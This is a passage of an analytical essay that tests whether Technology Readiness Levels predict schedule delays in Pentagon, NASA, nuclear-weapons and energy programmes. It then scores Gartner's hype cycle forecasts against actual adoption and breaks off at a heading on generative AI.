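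GAO attributes much of this difference to technology maturity. That's plausible, but the F-15EX is a new version of a fighter that entered service in the 1970s, and it would probably have been quicker to deliver than a hypersonic missile regardless of their TRLs. GAO says only that "some" programmes with mature technologies did better, and gives no rate to compare with the record of the other 18. Of the four programmes that entered specifically to deliver equipment quickly, only one has fully moved into production.

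Some programmes had no readiness score that could serve as a warning. Since 2018, 11 have started on the fast route without identifying any critical technologies. One was the XM30, an infantry combat vehicle. The Army identified its critical technologies only seven years after choosing the route, and then judged several of them immature.

A buyer and a seller may disagree about a technology's readiness score. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports GAO's findings on a new short-range missile to replace the Stinger. The Army's programme office rated some of the missile's technologies as less mature than the contractors, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, had reported. Officials weren't certain why, but suggested that the contractors might have read the definitions less strictly. A forecast based on the contractors' scores would have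 been more optimistic.

Among the Pentagon's largest programmes, GAO found that the 43 that had reached initial operational capability, when some units can use and maintain the equipment, took an average of 11 years to get there. Another 17 had not yet reached it and were expected to take more than 12 years on average. Those estimates are likely to rise, since several programmes have postponed tests and production decisions without moving the final date.

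### NASA's recent projects

NASA's recent record looks much better. GAO's *NASA* (2025) reports that three of 18 major projects in development had been delayed over the previous year. GAO's *NASA* (2026) reports delays in two of 18, totalling two months.

However, these are changes since the previous year's estimate. The two projects that slipped in 2026 were a quiet supersonic aircraft, the Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, and NISAR, a radar satellite built with India. Each was one month late by that measure and years late by another:

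| Project | Delay from original date | Delay from revised date | Delay from previous year's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Boom Flight Demonstrator | 45 months | 12 months | 1 month |
| NISAR | 34 months | 9 months | 1 month |

Anyone comparing TRLs with delays has to choose one of these columns. Dubos and colleagues used the original estimate, which is right for testing what people could have known at the start.

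NASA's projects are also a weaker test of whether TRLs predict delays than they once were, because most now reach a similar TRL before the agency sets their official schedules. NASA expects teams to finish developing their technologies around the time of the preliminary design review, and sets the schedule soon afterwards. GAO's *Assessments of Major NASA Projects* (2024) found that nine of the 11 projects with critical technologies had reached TRL 6 by that review. If nearly every project starts at the same level, TRLs can't explain why some finish late and others don't.

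GAO attributes recent delays mostly to causes other than immature technology. NISAR's launch was delayed after a different Indian mission failed and engineers had to make sure that the same fault wouldn't affect their rocket. The supersonic aircraft needed software updates and more taxi tests. A project to develop electric thrusters fell behind because of changes to its contract and requirements, parts that didn't meet their specifications, and a gap in government funding, which no assessment of a thruster's TRL could have predicted.

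### Separating readiness from other causes

Dubos and colleagues name other likely causes of delay, including system complexity, changing requirements and the manager's experience. They also cite Gupta and Wilemon's survey of large technology firms, in which about 58% of the people interviewed gave technological uncertainty as a major reason for delays.

Complexity is a particular problem because it can cause both a low TRL and a delay. An ambitious spacecraft is likely to need more new technology and to have more interfaces, more contractors and more chances for its requirements to change. If complexity explains some of the delays, getting every part to TRL 7 before starting would help, but by less than the gap between 78% and 19% in the NASA data suggests.

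Recent cancellations are hard to attribute to a single cause. The Navy cut its Constellation frigate programme from 20 ships to two after years of trouble settling the design. An Air Force official recommended cancelling OCX, the ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years and $7 billion. GAO had warned in 2019 that OCX's developers weren't acting on user feedback, and the list of unresolved problems was growing. A TRL for each component wouldn't necessarily have revealed either programme's problems.

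Researchers could separate these causes by comparing programmes that differ in readiness but are similar in size, complexity and funding. That would take far more than 28 programmes. In 2007, Dubos and colleagues asked for the release of more TRL and schedule data, particularly from the Air Force and the Pentagon. In 2014, El-Khoury and Kenley still complained that such data were scarce.

The Pentagon's fast route could supply some of what they need, because its programmes share a five-year limit and GAO has been recording their starting TRLs. GAO says the programmes it reviewed generally start with critical technologies at around TRL 5 or below. The NASA curve predicts that a five-year plan starting at TRL 5 will take about seven and a half years on average. This may be too pessimistic, since GAO rates these programmes by their least mature technology and the NASA study used averages, but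 it is a prediction about programmes that weren't used to fit the curve.

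## How long technologies take to climb the levels

To estimate how long a technology at a given TRL usually takes to become ready, researchers need transition times, meaning how long each technology took to get from one level to a higher one. Schedule slippage can't show this because it measures a programme against its own plan. Agencies and contractors rarely publish the dates when technologies reached each level, and much of the research depends on the NASA data on 19 aeronautical technologies.

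### Twelve technologies that reached TRL 9

Peisen and colleagues collected these data by interviewing NASA staff for a 1999 study commissioned by Langley Research Center. They followed 12 of the 19 technologies to TRL 9. The table gives the times for those 12 in years, summed from the individual steps that El-Khoury and Kenley reprint.

| Technology | TRL 1 to 5 | TRL 5 to 6 | TRL 6 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
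| Surface Movement Advisor (airport traffic software) | 1.8 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Particle imaging velocimetry (measures airflow) | 11.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Flow visualisation | 10.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Runway grooves | 1.3 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| Fly-by-light (controls linked by optical fibre) | 19.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Engine monitoring systems | 2.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Graphite fibre bushings | 7.6 | 1.9 | 5.7 |
| General aviation wing | 4.5 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
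| Propfan engine | 7.5 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| Electrical de-icing | 3.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| Supercritical wing | 4.5 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| Tiltrotor | 6.0 | 22.0 | 19.0 |

The full climb took between 3.4 and 47 years, with a median of about 14. Moving from TRL 6 to TRL 9 took between 1.3 and 19 years, with a median of about 5.4. Using that median as a forecast at TRL 6 would have been wrong by more than a factor of two for six of the 12 technologies.

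Even the median is uncertain. El-Khoury and Kenley describe a method that ranks the values and uses the binomial distribution to find two ranks that probably have the true median between them. For 12 technologies, the third and tenth values give a confidence interval of 1.5 to 12 years, at a level of about 96%. In *An Analysis of TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, Kenley and El-Khoury (2012) prefer the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, with repeats allowed, and takes the median of each. This usually gives a narrower range, but it can't add information about technologies that nobody asked about, including any that failed.

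The interviews also took place after the event, and Peisen and colleagues smoothed some figures when people couldn't remember exact times. Some of the results are suspiciously neat. The graphite bushings, for example, are listed at exactly 1.9 years for each of their eight steps, which looks like a total of about 15 years divided by eight.

It's also hard to know why a technology advanced slowly. Reeves, Kayat and Lim, in *Schedule Risks Due to Delays in Advanced Technology Development*, wanted to use past projects to simulate delays to a planned Moon base. They list three things an analyst should find out about each past project: whether it had enough money, whether a particular vehicle needed the technology, and whether the technology made that vehicle possible or only improved it. The table of transition times includes none of this, so a 22-year step could mean that the engineering was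 very hard or that the project spent much of that time waiting for funds or a customer.

### Fast starts and slow finishes

If some technologies are quicker to develop than others, a manager could use the time taken by the early steps to forecast how long the later ones will take. El-Khoury and Kenley tested this by correlating the times for each pair of steps across the NASA technologies. They used the logarithms of the times so that a few very long steps wouldn't dominate.

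Technologies that were slow through one early step were usually slow through the others. The correlation between the time taken to go from TRL 2 to TRL 3 and the time taken for the next step was 0.91, and four of the other five correlations among the first four steps were above 0.6. But the time a technology took to reach TRL 5 was practically unrelated to the time it took after TRL 6. Across the 12 technologies in the table, the rank correlation between the first and last columns is about −0.05. Particle imaging velocimetry, for example, took 11.5 years to reach TRL 5 and then 1.4 years to go from TRL 6 to TRL 9, while electrical de-icing took three years and then 12.

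One exception, which El-Khoury and Kenley don't discuss, is a correlation of −0.61 between the times taken for the first and last steps. Technologies that completed the first step quickly tended to take longer on the last. With only 12 technologies and a dozen pairs of early and late steps to compare, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that the pattern breaks because after TRL 6 technologies tend to move from a research laboratory to a team that builds an operational system. This is plausible, but the early correlations may be partly a product of the interviews. For 13 of the 19 technologies, the times for the steps from TRL 2 to TRL 3 and from TRL 3 to TRL 4 are identical. If people remembered roughly how long the early research took and split that time evenly between the steps, the reported times would correlate strongly even if the actual times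 did not.

In the MIT master's thesis *Analytic framework for TRL-based cost and schedule models*, El-Khoury (2012) developed several ways to forecast how long a technology's remaining steps would take. El-Khoury and Kenley compared ten of them with two simple benchmarks, which always predict the mean or median time for a step. They fitted each method to some of the technologies and tested it on others. For each test technology, they used the method to forecast seven steps from one known step, then six from two, and so on, making 28 forecasts in all.

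The best method was a form of autoregression, which predicts each step from the steps before it. Its combined error score was 11.2, about 15% lower than the median's 13.2. All the methods did worse on the last few steps, which matter most to someone waiting for a finished product.

The method was tested on unseen cases, but the test was weak. Ten methods were compared on the same 19 technologies, so some of the winner's lead is probably luck. Only 11 technologies were available for the late steps after the authors excluded the tiltrotor. They acknowledge that the method may have fitted quirks of this sample, and they think managers may do better with the bootstrapped median until someone validates the method on more data.

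### Whether uncertainty drops at TRL 6

GAO's advice to mature technologies before starting a product implies that the risk falls substantially around TRL 6 or 7. El-Khoury and Kenley tested this with the NASA data by measuring how much the time still needed to reach TRL 9 varied between technologies. The standard deviation stayed above ten years up to TRL 5 and fell to 5.6 years at TRL 6. They concluded that the data strongly supported GAO.

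The tiltrotor accounts for almost all of that fall, because its 22-year step from TRL 5 to TRL 6 counts toward the remaining time at TRL 5 but not at TRL 6. El-Khoury and Kenley call the tiltrotor a clear outlier and left it out of their main comparison of forecasting methods, but they included it in this calculation. The next table shows how much difference the tiltrotor makes.

| Current TRL | Spread of remaining time, all 12 | Spread without the tiltrotor |
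|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4 years | 6.4 years |
| 3 | 10.7 years | 5.3 years |
| 5 | 10.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 6 | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 7 | 4.0 years | 3.7 years |
| 8 | 3.2 years | 1.7 years |

The spread falls by about 5.2 years between TRL 5 and TRL 6 when the tiltrotor is included, but by only 0.2 years when it is excluded. Without the tiltrotor, the largest drop is between TRL 7 and TRL 8, and much of that comes from another single case, the supercritical wing, which spent 12 years on that step.

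Planners should allow for the chance of another delay like the tiltrotor's, but one technology isn't enough to establish the TRL at which that risk ends. If the tiltrotor had been stuck for 22 years between TRL 7 and TRL 8 instead, the same calculation would have put the threshold at TRL 8.

Some decline in the spread is also almost inevitable, since fewer steps remain. But the spread grows as a share of the average time remaining, from 47% at TRL 1 to 73% at TRL 6 when the tiltrotor is excluded. So a forecast made at TRL 6 will probably miss by fewer years than one made at TRL 1, but by a larger share of the time left.

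These findings don't contradict GAO's advice, since a buyer who waits until TRL 7 still has fewer uncertain years ahead. But the NASA data don't show a sudden drop in risk at TRL 6 that would make it a natural threshold.

### Larger datasets with weaker evidence

El-Khoury and Kenley's much larger dataset covered 582 technologies that the US Army commissioned between fiscal years 2005 and 2009. They read the dates off charts in Army briefings, with errors of up to half a year. Most technologies had only one or two recorded transitions, typically between TRL 3 and TRL 6.

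The bigger problem is that the dates were projections. The charts gave the date when each technology was supposed to reach a level, so the data show how long planners expected, or contractors promised, each step would take. The dataset would be the same if every technology had later run three years late. El-Khoury added random noise to the planned times, based on how much Pentagon projects had deviated from their plans in the past. That makes the times more scattered, as real ones would be, but it can't show which technologies were late or whether a technology at TRL 5 was more likely to be on time than one at TRL 3.

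El-Khoury and Kenley used the Army data to check whether the individual levels carry information about time. They compared the time for a single transition with the time for a longer stretch that included it, and found clear differences in all eight comparisons. However, a single transition always takes less time than a longer stretch that includes it, so with hundreds of technologies they were almost certain to find differences. The result doesn't show that one step typically takes longer than another.

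The planned dates in the Army dataset passed many years ago. Someone with access to the Army's later records could still test the planning by comparing those dates with what happened, including for any technologies the Army abandoned.

Crépin, El-Khoury and Kenley (2012) also tried to enlarge the evidence in *It's All Rocket Science*. They combined the NASA interviews with 27 records from a US Energy Department effort to stabilise nuclear materials left over from Cold War weapons production. The nuclear technologies had scores on other maturity scales, which the researchers converted into TRLs. They concluded that aerospace and nuclear technologies have very similar transition times.

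If that were right, planners in one field could borrow transition times from another. But Crépin and colleagues tried 33 ways of converting the scores and compared them partly by how closely the resulting nuclear times matched NASA's. A search like that makes a good match more likely even if the two fields differ. The nuclear technologies also went into use as one-off prototypes and never got past TRL 7, so the main comparisons covered only the steps between TRL 5 and TRL 7 and left out the last two, where the NASA times varied widely.

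### Simulating a warhead schedule

More recent models are intended for managers to use directly. Metcalf, Schendt and Vera (2022), in *Using Technology Readiness Levels to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, built one for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear warheads. It was meant to estimate, before the programme had a detailed schedule, when a modernised warhead would reach its first production unit, the first complete weapon off the line.

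The researchers collected TRL dates for about 400 components from cost reports, schedules and programme reviews. Many records had gaps, which they filled with the midpoint of the dates on either side. For instance, they estimated that a component that reached TRL 4 in quarter 24 and TRL 6 in quarter 31 had reached TRL 5 in quarter 28. They then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the time for each step and added the steps together to get a distribution for the whole climb to TRL 8.

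In their model, Metcalf and colleagues also assumed that a programme could enter production engineering once 80% of its components had reached TRL 6, and that the first production unit would be complete once 95% had reached TRL 8. These thresholds are more realistic for a large system than an average TRL, because the slowest few components largely determine when the system is ready.

But the model probably underestimates how long those slow components take. It uses normal distributions, which are symmetrical, whereas the NASA times include many short steps and a few very long ones. It also combines the steps as if they were independent. If two steps each have a standard deviation of two years, their total has a standard deviation of 2.8 years (√(2² + 2²)) when independent, but four years when perfectly correlated. El-Khoury and Kenley found strong correlations among the early steps, so the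 model may understate the risk for components that start at a low TRL.

Metcalf and colleagues identify another source of optimistic bias in their data. Their records came mostly from two programmes near completion and one about halfway through. Components that had already reached TRL 7 or 8 were more likely to be the easy ones, so the data would miss "the components that caused the program to slip schedule". Medical researchers handle the same problem by counting patients who are still alive at the end of a study as having survived at least that long. The same approach would work for components still stuck at TRL 5.

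The model hasn't been tested on unseen cases. Metcalf and colleagues compared its estimate for a new warhead with the actual timelines of two completed ones. The model predicted a longer development phase for the new warhead, which they attribute partly to its less mature components. This comparison is a reasonable check that the estimate is plausible, but nobody knew yet how long the new warhead would take.

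They also repeated the analysis with manufacturing readiness levels (MRLs), a similar scale for production, and found that these didn't determine the timeline. Some components had high MRLs and persistent manufacturing problems. Staff at the production sites explained that they often tied MRLs to programme milestones, whether or not anyone could reliably make the component. An MRL assigned this way rises on schedule regardless of production problems, so it can't be used to predict delays.

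### Inferring maturity from publications

Expert ratings take time and may be biased, so Rea and Kamp (2023), in *Is it Ready?*, looked for a measure of maturity that needs no experts. They searched databases of technical papers and calculated a technology's relative research volume (RRV) in each year:

RRV = 10 × log₁₀(papers that mention the technology / all papers in the database)

Rea and Kamp then measured how much each technology's RRV had changed over five, seven or ten years. If a technology's share of papers doubled from 1% to 2%, its RRV rose by about 3. They found that a change of about 2, equivalent to a 58% rise in the share, separated mature technologies from immature ones. The reasoning is presumably that research grows quickly while a technology still has problems to solve and levels off once the technology works.

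The method takes minutes, and Rea and Kamp sensibly suggest it as a first look before experts review a technology. But they chose and demonstrated the threshold on the same 60 data points, 31 mature and 29 immature, and they don't report how well it classified technologies left out of the analysis. Many of the data points are also related. Five of the immature technologies came from a single GAO report on quantum technology, and several others appear twice, first as immature and years later as mature.

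The labels are a problem too. Some came from GAO's judgements about maturity and others from programme events, such as the start of the F-35 fighter programme or the date when the Marines could first use the aircraft. The "not mature" label for autonomous driving in 2021 is based on its current research volume, so using research volume to predict that label is circular. This is only one case of many, however.

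Even if the threshold worked perfectly, it would apply to a search term rather than a component. "Additive manufacturing" may be mature for one engine part but not for another. The method also doesn't estimate transition times, so a manager could at best use it to identify technologies that are ready now, not to predict when immature ones will be.

### Which projects advance, and how many

Energy funders have data on projects that didn't advance, which the NASA interviews lack. The consultancy Technopolis Group used data from energy innovation programmes to model the probability that a project would reach a high TRL, particularly TRL 7 or above. The strongest predictors were the project's starting TRL, its expected final TRL and its duration, though the effect of duration was nonlinear. The size of the lead organisation had a weak effect, and the amount of funding had no statistically significant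 effect once the model accounted for the other factors.

Unsurprisingly, the starting and expected levels matter. A project that starts at TRL 6 and aims for TRL 7 has one step to complete, while one that starts at TRL 3 and aims for TRL 5 isn't meant to reach TRL 7. A harder test would be to have the model predict which of two projects with the same start and target will succeed.

Money may help more than the funding result suggests. Funders may give more to difficult projects, which would hide any benefit. Larger budgets also often go with longer projects, so the estimated effect of duration may include some of the effect of funding.

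Technopolis then combined the individual probabilities to forecast whole portfolios. Suppose one project has a 60% chance of reaching TRL 7 and another has a 30% chance. If the two are independent, there is an 18% chance that both succeed, a 54% chance that exactly one does and a 28% chance that neither does. The same calculation, which produces a Poisson binomial distribution, works for hundreds of projects. But energy projects aren't fully independent, because a change in policy or prices can affect many of them at once. A funder who ignores this will underestimate the chance of a very bad or very good year.

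Technopolis says the model has strong predictive power, but its account of the work gives no sample size, error rate or results for projects outside the data used to fit the model, so the claim is hard to assess. A fair test would fit the model to projects that ended before a certain date and then compare its probabilities with the outcomes of later projects.

Two other sources show how many technologies advance. The UK government's *Net Zero Innovation Portfolio and the Advanced Nuclear Fund* (2025) reports on 615 energy projects, most of which had finished. Of those that aimed to improve a technology, 74% raised its TRL and 54% raised it by two or more levels. The International Energy Agency's *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) reports much slower movement. About 40% of almost 400 pre-commercial designs and components had moved up a step since 2020, and only 3% of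 the technologies the agency tracks moved up two steps in five years.

Much of the gap comes from what each body counts. The IEA's steps are broad, such as from a large prototype to a demonstration, so a technology can gain a TRL without completing a step. The UK projects had all won public funding, whereas the IEA follows designs whether or not they are funded. The UK results also come from indicators collected from the projects. The IEA adds new entries every year, so some of its designs have had less than five years to advance.

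The IEA's figures are probably the better starting point for someone picking a technology from a watch list, because they include designs that didn't advance. In the NASA data, the median technology went from TRL 6 to TRL 9 in a little over five years. Over about the same period, most of the IEA's pre-commercial designs didn't move up even one level.

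## How Gartner's hype cycle compared with later adoption

Unlike a TRL, a position on Gartner's hype cycle comes with a forecast of when the technology will be widely adopted, rather than when it will be delivered or first used operationally. This should make the hype cycle easier to check than most readiness indices, but when the venture capitalist Michael Mullany looked for a retrospective in 2016, he found nothing useful and did one himself. Most checks so far have been unfavorable to Gartner, though some have serious flaws.

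### How analysts place a technology

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, introduced the hype cycle in 1995. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) plots a technology's visibility against its maturity. The curve has five phases, over which it rises steeply, falls sharply and then climbs again more gently.

| Phase | What happens | Share of the target audience using it |
|---|---|---|
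| Technology trigger | A breakthrough, demonstration or launch attracts publicity, usually before anyone can buy a usable product | Almost none |
| Peak of inflated expectations | Start-ups sell expensive first products, and their problems begin to show | Almost none |
| Trough of disillusionment | Some trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close | Under 5% |
| Slope of enlightenment | Better products arrive, and more companies learn where they are useful | Under 5%, rising to about 30% |
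| Plateau of productivity | Mainstream adoption begins | About 30% and rising |

Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by consensus. Early on, they know little about how well it works, so a position near the peak mainly reflects publicity. Positions near the plateau mainly reflect use, because by then the analysts have evidence on performance and adoption.

Counting news articles would not reproduce the chart, because analysts judge each technology's publicity relative to its importance. Linden and Fenn give the example of mesh networking, which links wireless devices directly to each other and mattered mostly to network operators. Even at the peak of its hype cycle, it might have received less coverage than a technology with a larger audience.

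A technology can also be at different points on the hype cycle for different uses, so a claim about its position is too vague to test unless it specifies the use. In 2003, speech recognition was on the "slope of enlightenment" in call centres but in the "trough of disillusionment" on desktop computers. Gartner (2014) put consumer 3D printing five to ten years from mainstream adoption, but expected business and medical uses to have the biggest impact over the next two to five years. A year later, Gartner (2015) reported that 3D printing was already in mainstream use in hospitals and clinics for items tailored to individual patients.

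Critics have also objected that the curve's vertical axis is ambiguous, since it can stand for either expectations or visibility (Steinert and Leifer, 2010, cited in Shi and Herniman, *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, 2023). Linden and Fenn used visibility in 2003, and Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Emerging Technologies, 2024* (2024) uses expectations. The two can move in opposite directions, for instance when a technology gets daily news coverage because people think it is failing.

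According to Linden and Fenn, media speculation drives the first part of the curve, while better performance and growing adoption drive the second. Only technologies that recover and succeed reach the second part. The curve has no branch for those that don't, which is a problem for anyone using it to forecast.

Shi and Herniman found that academic research had mostly confirmed that hype exists, using measures such as patents, press coverage and web searches. In one study they describe, Alkemade and Suurs analysed several thousand public statements about Dutch biofuels between 2000 and 2008, and found signs of hype cycles for all three fuels studied. Such studies show that expectations rise and fall, but they don't show that adoption follows on a predictable date.

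Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center accepts that the hype cycle isn't specifically based on data, but has defended the judgement of Gartner's analysts, saying that their placements often match the opinions of other leading observers. This is mild support at best, since experts who read the same news may well make the same mistakes.

### The 30% threshold and the three speeds

In the 2003 account, the plateau begins when about 30% of a technology's target audience "has adopted or is adopting" it. This threshold is more precise than most definitions of "mainstream", though it is unclear whether a company that has only signed a contract counts as adopting.

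The larger problem is that, as Linden and Fenn note, the audience for a technology can grow or shrink as the technology develops. Suppose Gartner forecasts mainstream adoption of a headset meant for 100 million households, which would require 30 million buyers, or 30%. If the makers give up on homes and sell to 200,000 surgeons, 60,000 buyers would be enough. A fair test has to measure adoption against the audience intended when Gartner made the forecast.

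Linden and Fenn classify technologies by how quickly they cross the hype cycle. "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, take two to four years, often with little publicity. "Normal" ones take five to eight years, and "long-fuse" ones, such as e-mail and the internet, take one or two decades. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, took 10 to 15 years to move from research into ordinary use, partly because programmers had to learn new skills.

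Almost any successful technology will fit one of these speeds in hindsight, but a forecaster has to choose the speed in advance. Linden and Fenn say that simple products that run on existing infrastructure tend to be fast, while technologies that need new regulation, scarce skills or a new distribution network tend to be slow. They also admit that the fastest technologies are hard to spot beforehand.

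Gartner now says that an innovation often takes three to five years to move through the cycle, which is shorter than the "normal" speed of 2003 and overlaps with it only at five years. Technologies may have become faster, but several of Gartner's own entries took much longer than three to five years or were expected to. Gartner (2008) listed 3D printing as already past the trigger, and six years later the consumer version was still five to ten years from the plateau, which implies a total of at least 11 years. Blockchain, the shared ledger behind Bitcoin, had already passed the peak when Gartner (2018) estimated that it needed another five to ten years to reach the plateau.

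The years-to-plateau bands on individual charts are more useful than either typical time. They range from less than two years to more than ten, and SmartData Collective (2012) notes that Gartner can also label a technology "obsolete before plateau".

### Energy technologies between 2003 and 2009

In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) tested the curve on Gartner's own charts by following 46 energy technologies from 2003 to 2009. Most disappeared from the charts before reaching the last stage. The average technology moved 0.23 stages a year. Dedehayir and Steinert had expected between 0.625 and 1, the rate needed to complete five stages in five to eight years.

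They calculated that a technology moving at the observed speed would take 21.76 years to complete the cycle. To get this figure, they divided five stages by the yearly rate, but a technology that starts in the first stage needs only four moves to reach the fifth. At 0.23 moves a year, that takes about 17.4 years. The same correction lowers the expected speed to between 0.5 and 0.8 moves a year, so the technologies were still moving at less than half the expected pace.

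The full-cycle estimates of 17 and 21 years are extrapolations from charts that cover seven years at most, in which the average technology would have moved between stages about one and a half times. They assume that technologies cross every stage at the same speed, but technologies might well slow down in the trough, where suppliers are failing, or speed up on the slope. A technology that never recovers from the trough has no full-cycle time because it never completes the cycle.

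Energy technologies often need new infrastructure, and Linden and Fenn used fuel cells, which need a distribution network, to illustrate what makes a technology long-fuse. Four moves in 10 to 20 years would be 0.2 to 0.4 moves a year, and the observed rate of 0.23 falls inside that range. Slow movement therefore doesn't contradict the 2003 account if Gartner had labelled these technologies as slow. A better test would have compared each technology's progress with the band printed beside it.

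The high dropout rate is harder for Gartner to explain, although leaving a chart isn't the same as failing. Analytics India Magazine (2016) noted that the Internet of Things and wearable devices, which Gartner had rated five to ten years from the mainstream in 2015, were missing from the following year's chart. The magazine could not tell whether they had succeeded or just stopped attracting attention. By 2018, "IoT platforms" were on the chart, again five to ten years away. The dropout rate depends on whether researchers count this as the same technology under a new name.

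### Counting complete cycles

Mullany's *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) covered many more kinds of technology. Mullany, who had marketed software for companies such as VMware and Netscape, reviewed all 17 Emerging Technologies charts from 2000 to 2016, with more than 200 entries, and concluded that "the median technology doesn't obey the Hype Cycle". He thinks people believe in the pattern because they remember the technologies that recovered and forget the rest.

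The first chart, from 1995, shows why memory is a poor guide to the hype cycle's accuracy. Object-oriented programming became so common that people stopped noticing it. "Emergent computing" disappeared from public discussion. Speech recognition looked almost finished but, Mullany writes, took decades longer to mature. Someone who remembers only object-oriented programming and speech recognition would think the chart reliably listed what was coming, though a little early.

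The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) extended Mullany's work with more Gartner data and its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and disappointment to wide adoption. Six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover.

Together these estimates imply that about half of the technologies entered the trough. If four in ten of those recover, and the recoveries make up a fifth of all technologies, the share entering is 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. The rest either became popular without a slump or faded without a clear one. The calculation assumes that every technology that recovers also reaches wide adoption, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

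Neither figure is precise. The newspaper gave the first as "maybe a fifth" and didn't explain in the column how it classified each case. Its count also includes technologies that fell into the trough recently and may still recover. A technology that entered the trough in 2022 had only two years to climb out before the count, so including it would make the hype cycle look worse than it is.

It is hard to tell, even in hindsight, whether a technology went through a trough. The Economist names cloud computing as one that skipped the cycle, with "no euphoria and no bust". But Gartner (2009) put cloud computing at the peak and called the hype "deafening", and Gartner (2010) expected business users to become disillusioned soon. This disagreement could mean that Gartner's prediction of a slump was wrong or that The Economist missed a complete cycle. The two may also be describing different groups,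 since software buyers can complain while sales keep rising.

Dedehayir and Steinert had the same difficulty when they reviewed 23 patterns that other researchers had published. They accepted only four, or 17%, as full hype cycles, with a peak, a slump and a recovery. That is close to The Economist's figure of one-fifth, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Researchers who study hype usually choose hyped technologies, which would raise the share, but many of their data series may have ended before a recovery could begin, which would lower it.

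All of these counts depend on which technologies Gartner chose to show. In 2018, it picked 35 for the Emerging Technologies chart from more than 2,000 that it tracked, and in 2009 it said it favoured those that were especially hyped. Technologies on its other charts may have attracted less hype and succeeded more often. Mullany's result therefore applies to Gartner's most famous chart rather than to its forecasting as a whole.

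### Twelve forecasts with deadlines

Whether a technology follows the curve is a separate question from whether it is adopted when Gartner predicted, because it could skip the trough and still reach 30% of its audience by the predicted date.

The 12 forecasts below come from Gartner's press releases between 2006 and 2018 and from the 2017 chart as reported in City AM's *Gartner Hype Cycle 2017* (2017). Each has a deadline that has passed and names a product or service most people would recognise. This excludes labels such as "collective intelligence" and "green IT", because it's unclear what adopting them would mean.

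The audience is households or adults for consumer products and companies for business products. The verdicts are rough judgements, not survey results, of whether a technology was above or below 30% adoption at the deadline. Cases that are close or that depend on the choice of audience therefore count as unclear.

| Technology | Forecast made | Years to plateau | Deadline | Past 30% by then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
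| Corporate semantic web | 2006 | 5–10 | 2016 | No |
| Cloud computing | 2008 | 2–5 | 2013 | Unclear: large companies probably, small ones probably not |
| Microblogging | 2008 | 2–5 | 2013 | Unclear: many large companies, but not the public |
| Video telepresence | 2008 | 2–5 | 2013 | No |
| E-book readers | 2009 | 2–5 | 2014 | Unclear: close to the line in the US |
| Internet TV | 2009 | Under 5 | 2014 | Yes, in the US |
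| Virtual worlds | 2009 | Under 5 | 2014 | No |
| Media tablets | 2010 | Under 5 | 2015 | Yes, in rich countries |
| Consumer 3D printing | 2014 | 5–10 | 2024 | No |
| Virtual reality | 2017 | 2–5 | 2022 | No |
| Virtual assistants | 2018 | 2–5 | 2023 | Yes, probably before 2020 |
| 5G | 2018 | 2–5 | 2023 | Unclear: yes in North America and China, not worldwide |

Three of the 12 clearly met the deadline, five clearly missed it, and four were unclear. Counting all the unclear cases as correct would give Gartner seven out of 12. Gartner attached no probabilities to these forecasts, so the exact number it should have got right is unknown. If each forecast had meant an 80% chance and the forecasts were independent, the probability of seven or fewer being correct would be only about 7%.

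The sample of 12 is small and not random. Press releases feature the technologies that Gartner's analysts find most exciting, which are probably harder to forecast than the dull ones. Requiring that people recognise the product also favours famous successes and failures.

One instructive miss was video telepresence, which meant expensive meeting rooms with life-size images of the other participants. Gartner correctly identified the cost as the main obstacle. People eventually adopted video meetings in huge numbers, but mostly on laptops and phones they already owned. A forecast that the rooms would spread was therefore wrong, although a broader forecast of video meetings would have been right about the direction and years too early.

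The corporate semantic web was a set of standards for labelling company documents so that software could work with their meaning. Gartner (2006) expected it to be mainstream by 2016. In 2018, knowledge graphs, which have a similar aim, were still on Gartner's hype cycle for emerging technologies, at an earlier stage than blockchain.

In 2016, Gartner estimated that virtual reality was five to ten years from mainstream adoption. A year later, citing steady progress, it shortened the estimate to two to five years, which moved the latest expected date from 2026 to 2022. Far fewer than 30% of households had headsets by 2022, and the same was almost certainly true by 2026.

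Repeating an estimate can also hide a delay. Gartner gave cloud computing two to five years in 2008 and again in 2009, which moved the latest expected date from 2013 to 2014 without Gartner announcing a delay. A researcher who scores only the latest chart will miss this. The fairest approach is to score the first estimate for each technology and treat later changes as revisions. GAO's original-date column allows a similar comparison for NASA's projects.

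Gartner did better when it predicted that technologies would be slow to reach mainstream adoption. In 2009 and 2010, it put 3D printing, mobile robots and human augmentation more than five years away from it. It said the same of driverless vehicles in 2010. None of the four was mainstream five years later. Gartner also warned in 2006 that networks of small wireless sensors would need more than ten years. These warnings were useful to buyers. But "more than five years" has no deadline, so a technology that takes 50 years or never arrives can't prove the prediction wrong.

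The successes were mostly consumer products that ran on networks people already had, such as internet TV. In 2003, Linden and Fenn had classed video on demand as a "ghost", a technology that works but doesn't attract enough users, though they allowed that ghosts could return. By 2009, home connections were faster and services such as Hulu were available. Gartner expected internet TV to become mainstream in under five years, which it did in the US.

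As a crude comparison, a forecaster who predicted that nothing on the chart would reach 30% adoption by its deadline would have been right in five of the eight clear cases, while Gartner was right in three. The difference is too small to establish that pessimism is better, and giving every technology the same forecast would not help a company choose between tablets and virtual worlds. But Gartner's bands would need to beat that forecaster on a much larger sample before anyone relied on them for dates.

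### Generative AI

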